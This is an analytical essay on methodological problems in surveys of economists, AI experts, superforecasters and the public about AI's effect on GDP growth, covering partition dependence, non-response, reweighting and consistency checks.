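In the comments on *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Connacher Murphy attributed the gap to the difficulty of measuring low probabilities, not to framing in general. Older surveys support this reading. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes several studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on the chance of extinction within 50 years. The medians varied by a factor of 100,000, from 0.00001% to 1%. The means stayed between 11% and 18%, as did the percentage of people who put the chance at 50% or more. The extreme variation was therefore in the estimates of people who thought extinction unlikely.

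Karger told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, since most of the evidence comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%. Percentile questions about growth avoid this problem, because nobody has to state a chance below 10%, but it may affect questions about the chance of explosive growth. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 25% chance that world growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. The experts' figure is within the 20–80% range and the superforecasters' is well below it, so the size of the gap between the two groups may depend partly on the question format.

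A survey could reduce the difficulty by showing each answer in two forms as the respondent types it, such as "0.5%, or 5 in 1,000". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving statistics in several formats and suggests frequencies may be clearer than percentages for chances below 1%. Using the same denominator throughout would prevent people from mistaking a bigger number for a bigger chance.

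### Preset ranges

Organisers can also divide the possible growth rates into ranges and ask for the probability of each. Central banks often ask about inflation this way. The answers are easy to combine, and they describe a respondent's whole distribution without anyone fitting a curve to three percentiles. But the organisers have to choose the ranges, and respondents tend to spread their probability across whatever ranges they are given.

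In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) call this partition dependence. They suggest that people typically begin by giving every option the same probability, as if they knew nothing, and then adjust too little for what they do know. With $n$ ranges, a simple version is

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}$$

where $p$ is the probability the person really gives a range, $r$ is the probability she reports, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards an even spread.

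Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, and a forecaster sees a 30% chance of growth below 2%, a 55% chance of 2–4% and a 15% chance of more than 4%. Two surveys each offer five ranges, including one for 2–4%. The first survey has three ranges below 2% and one above 4%, while the second has one below 2% and three above 4%.

| Growth | Her belief | Answer with three low ranges | Answer with three high ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
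| Below 2% | 30% | 36% | 28% |
| 2–4% | 55% | 48% | 48% |
| Above 4% | 15% | 16% | 24% |

Her reported chance of growth above 4% is 1.5 times as large in the second survey as in the first. The distortion is worst for unlikely outcomes. If the top range started at 15% growth and she believed it had a 1% chance, she would report 4.8%. So if a survey includes several ranges for explosive growth in order to measure its probability, those ranges could account for much of the probability that forecasters report.

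Respondents may also have a good reason to let the ranges influence their answers. If organisers who know the subject include a range for growth above 15%, a respondent who had never considered such growth might conclude that experts take it seriously. Her answer would then partly reflect the organisers' views.

Earlier answers can have a similar influence. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) model the probabilities that experts report when they answer online or in a workbook, without an interviewer. In their model, the reported probability is a weighted average of the expert's real probability, a term for the pull of the ranges, and two anchors from her answers to previous questions. They aim to estimate the weights and then remove the biases.

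Respondents to the economic effects survey supplied their own GDP growth rates instead of choosing from preset ranges, but their earlier answers still had many chances to influence later ones. They forecast growth from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 before they reached the two long-run windows, and then gave eight forecasts for each window. Someone who had just written 2.2% for 2026 could easily use that figure as a starting point for 2025–2029. Some similarity between those forecasts is reasonable because 2026 falls within that window, but growth in 2026 is a poor guide to growth in the 2040s.

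Partition dependence could also affect the scenario probabilities, because the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios are three preset options. An even spread would give each a third. If economists' average answers contained the same pull as in the example above, their underlying probability for the rapid scenario would be about 9%, not the reported 14%. Adding a fourth option for AI stagnation, along the lines Bouchard wanted, would then lower the reported figure to about 12%. The combined probability of stagnation and slow progress would be about 42%, up from 39% for the slow scenario alone, without any economist changing their mind.

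These figures may exaggerate the effect on economists. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found weaker partition dependence among people with more relevant experience and among those with stronger preferences. Their experiments involved choices, such as how to divide money between beneficiaries, so the result may not carry over to probabilities. If it does, answer ranges would matter least for economists' forecasts of ordinary growth and most for the public's forecasts of growth under rapid AI progress. Economists also have little experience of rapid AI progress.

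### What counts as a substantial increase?

Some organisers avoid numbers altogether and ask whether respondents agree with a statement. Kent Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* poll asked economists whether "use of artificial intelligence over the next ten years" would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" to the US and Western Europe "over the subsequent two decades". A companion statement predicted that AI's impact on those growth rates would be substantially bigger than the internet's had been over the past two decades. The 50 panellists voted as follows:

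| Vote | Substantial increase | Substantially bigger than the internet's impact |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 1 | 0 |
| Agree | 16 | 5 |
| Uncertain | 21 | 31 |
| Disagree | 0 | 3 |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 0 |
| Did not answer | 11 | 11 |

The wording doesn't define a "substantial" increase. An extra 0.2 percentage points of annual growth from AI could count, and so could a full point. Over twenty years, the first would make people about 4% richer than otherwise, and the second about 22% richer.

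Christian Leuz and Karl Whelan held similar views but voted differently. Leuz agreed with the statement but gave his answer a low confidence score, because he was very unsure how large the increase would be. Whelan thought the effect was probably positive but voted "uncertain", because he didn't think anyone could know whether it would be substantial. A summary of the votes would count Leuz as an optimist and Whelan as undecided, even though both were unsure about the size of the effect.

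"Increase" is ambiguous too, because the statement doesn't give a baseline. John Vickers agreed with the statement, assuming a comparison with a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout also agreed. He was certain that AI would raise growth by that standard but unsure whether growth would exceed the rates of past decades. Nicholas Bloom strongly disagreed and pointed to the decline in growth since the 1950s. He and Eeckhout may differ less about AI's contribution than their votes imply.

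An "uncertain" vote can also mean different things. Panellists rated their confidence in their answers, and the scores of those who voted "uncertain" ranged from 1 to 10. Costas Meghir gave a 10, perhaps because he was sure that nobody can know. Patrick Honohan gave a 1 and wrote that it was too early to say.

Ten more panellists were uncertain about the statement comparing AI with the internet, even though the comparison gave everyone the same yardstick. Olivier Blanchard wrote that economists have a hard time assessing the internet's effect on productivity, and Leuz said much the same. A comparison with another technology makes the question more precise only if respondents know how large that technology's effect was.

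The comparison can also make an expert's votes look inconsistent. Sergei Guriev and Imran Rasul were uncertain whether AI would raise growth substantially, but both agreed that its impact would be substantially bigger than the internet's. These votes are consistent if they think the internet did little for growth. A reader who saw only the second vote could mistake them for strong optimists about AI.

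Vague words also make it hard to tell later who was right. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* discusses phrases such as "fair chance", which forecasters are likely to remember as a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did. If AI turns out to add 0.4 points a year to growth, panellists who agreed and those who disagreed could both think they were right. Someone who forecast 2.5% growth can't reinterpret the number afterwards.

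Karger's team also used verbal options. Before the numerical forecasts, the published questionnaire has a question about AI's effect on economic growth by 2050, with three answers:

- a limited effect, much like that of social media or mobile computing
- a substantial but manageable effect, like that of electrification or personal computers
- a bigger boost than any previous technological revolution, including the Industrial Revolution

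These options are more specific than "substantial", but they don't correspond to growth rates. By most estimates, British output per person grew by well under 1% a year in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution. An economist who expects AI to add one percentage point to annual growth could choose the third option if she compares yearly growth rates, or the second if she compares how much each technology eventually changed the economy. Someone who expects AI to matter more than electrification but less than the Industrial Revolution has no option that fits.

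The same people also forecast GDP growth, so Karger's team could check what each option means in practice by comparing the growth forecasts of the people who chose it. If those who chose the second option gave forecasts ranging from 2% to 6%, readers would learn very little about growth from its label.

The verbal answers could also help show how many of the economists who forecast 2.5% for 2045–2049 expect AI to offset ageing and how many just copied the recent average. Those who expect AI to offset ageing should choose at least the electrification option, because offsetting ageing would take a large contribution from AI. Those who copied the average might well choose the social media option.

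## How much depends on who answers and whose answers are kept?

The economists' median growth forecasts in the economic effects survey come from about 65 people. Roughly two thousand other economists received an invitation but didn't send a forecast, and the organisers left out some of the forecasts they did receive. The medians could have been different if more economists had responded or if the organisers had kept every forecast, even with everyone's views on AI unchanged.

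### From 4,866 invitations to 121 experts

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists, AI company staff and AI policy researchers. Only 147 of them (3%) finished the survey, and the team kept the answers of 121.

| Group | Invited | Finished | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | at least 2,063 | 90 | 69 |
| AI company staff | at most 2,209 | 30 | 27 |
| AI policy researchers | at most 594 | 27 | 25 |
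| Superforecasters | 54 | 38 | 38 |
| General public | 1,395 | 401 | 401 |

The first three invitation figures are limits because the organisers' lists of company staff and policy researchers contain duplicates, and the figure for economists is calculated by subtracting those two groups from the 4,866. Company staff were the hardest to recruit, and about 1.4% of them finished, compared with 4% of economists and 5% of policy researchers.

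The organisers sought three groups of economists: those who write about AI, those who write about growth or technological change, and well-known economists. They searched a database of economics papers and ranked authors by citations, adjusted for each paper's age. They also invited speakers from events on the economics of AI and staff of the 100 top-ranked economics institutions. For the well-known group, they invited Nobel Prize winners, current and former members of the Clark Center's US panel, and 200 highly ranked authors at US institutions. They hoped for 50 people from each group, but the final sample has 24 who write about AI, 43 who write about growth or technological change, and two well-known economists.

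The organisers removed 21 economists, almost a quarter of those who finished the survey, from the final sample. They had used an AI agent with web search to check that people met criteria such as having a PhD and enough citations. The version they used before sending invitations was unreliable, so they ran a better one after the survey closed and removed people based on the new results. The criteria concern careers rather than forecasts, so there is no obvious reason for the removals to favour one view. But the organisers made the final decisions after the answers were in, and readers could judge those decisions better if they could see the medians with the 21 economists included.

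The economists who took part differ a lot from those the organisers invited:

| | Participants | Everyone invited |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years' experience | 26% | 57% |
| Under 45 years old | 59% | 36% |
| North America | 35% | 55% |
| Europe | 60% | 41% |
| Fewer than 1,000 citations | 42% | 25% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% |
| No article in the top five journals | 63% | 44% |
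| In the well-known group | 3% | 11% |

In their summary for general readers, Karger and colleagues call the participants "69 leading economists". Many are established researchers, but few of the most eminent people on the list took part. The forecasts are for the US economy but come mainly from economists in Europe, which is a little odd.

### Who gives up a working day?

Experts earned $100 an hour, or $800 for eight hours of forecasting. That is good money for a junior academic in much of Europe, but a senior American professor may earn more from a day of consulting, and an engineer at a leading AI company may earn more on a normal workday. The pay could therefore explain part of the skew in the table. The task probably also appealed to people who find AI interesting and think it makes sense to put a number on growth in 2050, while economists who consider such forecasts worthless had little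 reason to accept the invitation.

Earlier surveys of AI researchers took much less time and got more replies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a response rate of 21%. Its organisers worried that researchers with strong views would be more likely to answer, so they kept the survey to 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation. They compared 406 respondents with 399 people who hadn't replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. In 2019, other researchers wrote to the 352 people who had answered that survey. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, 24% replied, and none of the demographic traits it measured clearly predicted who did. More recent response rates are lower. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, reports a rate of 10.6% and cites 15% for the 2023 survey by Grace and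 colleagues.

A low response rate doesn't by itself make a result wrong. If $r$ is the share of invited people who answer, the error in the average forecast is

$$\bar{y}_{\text{answered}} - \bar{y}_{\text{invited}} = (1-r)\,(\bar{y}_{\text{answered}} - \bar{y}_{\text{declined}})$$

If the people who answer a survey forecast 3% growth on average and those who decline would have forecast 4%, a response rate of 3% makes the survey's average 0.97 percentage points too low. A response rate of 21% still leaves it 0.79 points too low. The gap between the two groups' forecasts matters far more than the response rate, but nobody has measured that gap.

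Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who blogged about taking part, suspects that the difference between those who answer and those who don't is large among AI company staff. The blogger had expected AI experts' growth forecasts for the late 2040s to be five or ten times higher than they were, and wonders whether only the employees who saw the least impact from AI were willing to take time away from their work. Someone who believes the next two years will transform the economy may well decide that a questionnaire paying $100 an hour isn't worth the time.

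People who expect AI to change the economy dramatically may instead be the most eager to tell economists about it. LEAP's recruitment gives some support to both ideas. Murphy and colleagues found that employees of top AI labs made up 18% of invited experts but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on risks from advanced AI, made up 14% of invited experts and 28% of respondents. When the team gave this second group less weight, the overall results barely changed. That is reassuring for LEAP's early questions, which were mostly about AI's capabilities and use, but less so for growth forecasts.

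Each LEAP survey takes less effort. LEAP pays experts about $167 for each monthly survey, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. About 7% of the experts on its lists completed at least one, roughly twice the response rate of the economic effects survey. Industry experts again had the lowest rate, at 3.5%. But LEAP needs its experts to answer repeatedly, and the number of completed expert surveys fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

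The organisers of a long survey could learn more about the people who decline by asking a random sample of them a single question that takes minutes to answer, such as their GDP forecast under the rapid scenario. If their median forecast were close to the main survey's, the eight-hour task would probably not have selected for unusual views about growth.

### Weighting the economists

Karger and colleagues tried to correct for the skewed sample by giving some economists' forecasts more weight than others. They used raking, a method common in opinion polls, to match the sample to the people invited by years of experience and continent. Everyone starts with the same weight. The analyst adjusts the weights until each experience group has the right share, then does the same for continents. Adjusting for continent changes the experience shares, so the analyst repeats both steps until the shares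 stop changing.

Dividing each group's share of the invitations by its share of the sample gives the adjustments for the first round:

| | Participants | Everyone invited | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years' experience | 31% | 15% | × 0.48 |
| 11–20 years | 44% | 28% | × 0.64 |
| More than 20 years | 26% | 57% | × 2.19 |
| North America | 35% | 55% | × 1.57 |
| Europe | 60% | 41% | × 0.68 |

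After one round, a North American with more than 20 years' experience therefore counts as much as about 3.4 average participants, while a European with less than ten years' experience counts as much as a third of one. The final weights are similar, ranging from 0.3 to 4.2 times the average.

The weights moved the economists' medians as follows:

| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, unconditional, both windows | 2.5% | 2.5% |
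| Growth, rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth, rapid scenario, 2045–2049 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, unconditional | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 58.0% | 55.0% |

Karger and colleagues write that reweighting has minimal effects on their results. This is true of the unconditional growth forecasts but less true of the other results. For the late 2040s, reweighting shrinks the gap between the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast from 1.5 percentage points to 1.0, which removes a third of the extra growth that economists seem to expect from rapid progress. Without the weights, the survey's method of converting growth rates into levels would have given a 2050 GDP of about $59.5 trillion under the rapid scenario, instead of $54.7 trillion. The economy would then be 36% larger than in the unconditional forecast,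 rather than 25%.

The weights are still defensible, because they suggest that experienced and North American economists expect less growth from rapid AI progress than their younger European colleagues do, and far fewer of the first group answered than the organisers invited. If the most eminent economists are more cautious still, even 3.5% is too high an estimate for everyone invited, but two well-known economists are too few to show whether they are.

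Weighting also makes the medians less certain, because it gives a few people a lot of influence. If experience and continent are unrelated among the participants, a standard approximation implies that the weighted sample of 69 is about as informative as an unweighted sample of 39.

### What the weights can't repair

On the same assumption, only about six of the 69 economists are North Americans with more than 20 years' experience. They carry about 31% of the total weight and represent many hundreds of invited people. Raking treats them as typical of the colleagues who declined.

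Economists who take part in a survey may have different views about AI from those who don't, even if they are similar in experience and continent. Suppose there are 200 economists similar in both, half of whom would forecast 3% growth under the rapid scenario and half 6%. If 9% of the first half take part and 3% of the second, the survey gets nine forecasts of 3% and three of 6%, with a median of 3%. Giving all twelve people more weight makes this lopsided group count for more without restoring the missing forecasts of 6%. Weights for experience and continent can remove a bias in views about AI only to the extent that those views are correlated with experience and continent.

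The organisers could have weighted responses by other traits, such as citations or membership of the well-known group. Because the sample was small, they used a short list of traits and left out those closely related to one another. The well-known group made up 11% of invitations but 3% of the sample, and restoring its 11% share would have given that much weight to the answers of two people.

Even perfect weights would only reproduce the views of the people the organisers chose to invite, and there is no single correct mix of invitees. For example, one group consisted of people who write about growth and technology. The organisers found 2,203 of them at top institutions and invited a random 1,000. Inviting all 2,203 would have changed the mix of economists the weights were meant to match. The survey's results for economists therefore depend partly on which publications, institutions and conferences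 the organisers searched.

Karger and colleagues did not weight the responses from AI experts, superforecasters or the general public, and they say in the paper that those results describe the people who took part rather than the wider groups. The summary for general readers omits this distinction and says that responses were reweighted to correct for non-response bias.

### How the mix of experts changes the median

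Combining different kinds of experts adds another choice. Economists make up 57% of the experts in the economic effects survey but only 23% in LEAP's February 2026 wave. Another 22% of LEAP's experts were computer scientists, a group the economic effects survey didn't recruit separately. Here are the median growth forecasts under the rapid scenario:

| Group | 2025–2029, economic effects survey | 2025–2029, LEAP | 2045–2049, economic effects survey | 2045–2049, LEAP |
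|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | – | 5.0% | – | 5.5% |
| All experts | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| General public | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

In the first window, LEAP's experts as a whole forecast growth half a point higher than those in the economic effects survey, although its economists forecast 0.3 points lower. The combined medians in the row for all experts can therefore mislead readers into thinking that every kind of expert in LEAP was more optimistic.

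For 2045–2049, the combined median is 4.0% in the economic effects survey and 5.0% in LEAP. To estimate how much of this gap comes from the mix of economists and AI experts, we can keep each survey's forecasts and change only the share of economists. By interpolation between the published quartiles, the economic effects survey's median would be about 4.6% with 23% economists and 77% AI experts. LEAP's median would be about 4.7% with 57% economists. The mix therefore explains about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points of the gap, and differences between people of the same type explain the rest.

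Comparing economists with economists leaves half a point, 3.5% against 4.0%. But 3.5% is the weighted figure. Without weights, the economists in the economic effects survey also said 4.0%, so the whole remaining gap is no bigger than the effect of one decision about how to analyse the data. (In the first window, removing the weights widens the gap between the two groups of economists, from 0.3 points to 0.5.)

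The dates of the two surveys don't explain the pattern well. If AI news over the winter had raised everyone's expectations, superforecasters should have given higher forecasts in LEAP too, but theirs were lower in both windows. But with 35 superforecasters in one survey and 54 in the other, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Karger and colleagues report in their abstract that experts expect growth of around 4% under the rapid scenario. This is the combined median, which would have been higher if they had recruited more engineers or fewer economists, and there is no correct ratio between the two. LEAP's organisers give each of their four types of expert equal weight in their main results, which keeps the method consistent from month to month, although equal weighting is also a choice. The weighting mattered little in LEAP's first three waves, where Murphy and colleagues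 found only small differences between types of experts. For growth in the 2040s the differences are large, so separate medians for each group are more informative than any average.

### Checking forecasts for contradictions

After people had answered, the organisers of the economic effects survey ran a series of automatic checks on each person's median forecasts. Six of them apply to GDP growth:

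| What the check flags | Is it a contradiction? | A consistent view that it would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional forecast outside the range of the three scenario forecasts | Yes, if the scenarios cover every possible future | None |
| Unconditional forecast very far from the probability-weighted average of the scenario forecasts | Not for medians | A small chance of enormous growth |
| Forecasts that don't steadily rise or steadily fall from slow to rapid | No | Moderate progress helps growth, but rapid progress causes upheaval |
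| AI affecting growth in the opposite direction to the one most respondents expect | No | Rapid progress lowers growth because many people stop working |
| AI affecting growth in opposite directions in the two windows | No | After rapid progress, firms finish adopting AI before 2045 |
| Growth below −2% or above 30% a year | No | Explosive growth |

Only the first of these is logically necessary. Under each scenario, growth has at most a 50% chance of falling below the lowest of the three medians. It therefore has at most a 50% chance of doing so overall, so the unconditional median can't be below the lowest of the three. By the same reasoning, it can't be above the highest.

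The argument assumes that the three scenarios cover every possibility, but they don't for people who took each one exactly as written. Someone who thinks AI will soon stall could then forecast 1.8% growth overall and 2.0% under the slow scenario, and someone who expects AI to go far beyond the rapid scenario could forecast 12% overall and 10% under it. Both would fail the check without contradicting themselves.

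The organisers chose the limit of 30% a year to catch typing and unit errors, and regarded it as lenient. It is also the common cut-off for explosive growth, and Bayesian Investor's median forecast in LEAP, 32% a year, would have exceeded it. The check misses one of the most likely mistakes, which is entering total growth over five years instead of the yearly rate. Someone who meant 2.5% would type 13%, and if she did this in every box, her answers would pass all six checks.

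The organisers emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose forecasts failed any check. Each email explained the check and listed the affected answers. It encouraged people to correct misunderstandings and slips, but told them they could keep any answers that reflected their real beliefs. Those who spent a lot of time on the review could get another $50. Members of the public received no such email, although their answers had many of the same problems.

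Afterwards, the organisers excluded forecasts only for failing the first check. If a person's unconditional GDP forecast for a window was still outside the range of her scenario forecasts, they removed all her GDP forecasts for that window and kept the rest of her answers. They did not exclude forecasts just because the person expected growth above 30%.

### Fewer errors or more conventional answers?

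Revisions and exclusions together changed the medians for the rapid scenario like this:

| Group | 2025–2029, before | 2025–2029, after | 2045–2049, before | 2045–2049, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (weighted) | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 4.0% | 3.7% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.9% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

Seven of the eight medians fell and one stayed the same. The unconditional medians hardly moved, and the largest change among them was a fall from 3.0% to 2.8% in the public's forecast for the late 2040s. The organisers say the forecasts became slightly more conservative, and the effect is small compared with the respondents' own uncertainty.

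The superforecasters' fall of half a percentage point may mean less than it seems to. There were 38 of them, so the first median was the average of the 19th and 20th answers, which would be 4.5% if those answers were 4% and 5%. Removing three people, or persuading one or two to revise, could have lowered the median to 4%.

The fall in the public's median is more informative because it can't come from revisions. The organisers excluded 26% of the public's GDP forecasts for the first window and 29% for the second, compared with 4% and 7% of the economists'. The medians in the table come from the 261 of 401 members of the public who had usable forecasts for both windows. For the median to fall from 5.0% to 4.5%, at least half of the 140 people left out must have forecast growth of 5% or more in the late 2040s.

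Thinking Aides' *Groupthink*, a blog post drafted with help from AI models, objects that excluding incoherent answers selects members of the public for statistical literacy instead of for what they believe about the economy. The exclusions removed a large part of the public sample, which is consistent with this. But if a person forecasts 6% growth overall and less than 4% under every scenario, it isn't clear which number is her belief. Careless answers also tend to be too high, since growth can't plausibly be much below zero but there is no obvious upper limit on what someone might type, so excluding them would lower the median and make it more accurate. The public's 4.5% still describes people who are comfortable with conditional forecasts, and they may expect different things from AI than other Americans do.

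The emails to experts could also push them towards the majority view. The check on the direction of AI's effect flags a forecast because more than 85% of respondents disagree with it, and an email about it could make a thoughtful dissenter doubt herself. The organisers reduced the pressure by stating that nobody had to revise and by paying for time spent rather than for changes, but being singled out is still a hint to revise. A forecaster who entered 35% for the 2040s might settle for 20% after a team at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities tells her that her answer looks surprising.

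It is unclear whether this happened often, because the published medians combine corrected typing errors with changes of mind. The economists' results suggest the effect on typical forecasts was small. It could be larger for the few people who expect a boom, but medians show little about their forecasts.

The team's analysis of why experts disagree also left out people whose calculated variance was negative. For the first window, this removed 22% of the AI experts and 7% of the economists. Some of them had probably answered carelessly, but the rule also removes people whose answers are coherent. It would remove the forecaster from the section on percentiles, who sees an 8% chance of a 15% boom, if she thinks only rapid AI progress could cause it. Her three unconditional percentiles are all 2%, so the curve fitted to them doesn't account for the boom, and the calculation gives a negative variance.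 Her growth forecast depends heavily on the pace of AI progress, so leaving out people like her makes that pace look less important as a source of disagreement about growth.

Organisers can correct mistakes with less risk of discouraging unusual views if they ask all respondents, including the public, to confirm their answers, whether or not a check has flagged them. Showing doubling times beside the answers, as suggested earlier, could also help catch anyone who typed five-year totals, a mistake the existing checks miss. Organisers could also check for real contradictions then, while respondents still remember their reasoning. If organisers published the number and direction of revisions after each check, readers could see how many people had fixed an error and how many had moved towards the majority.
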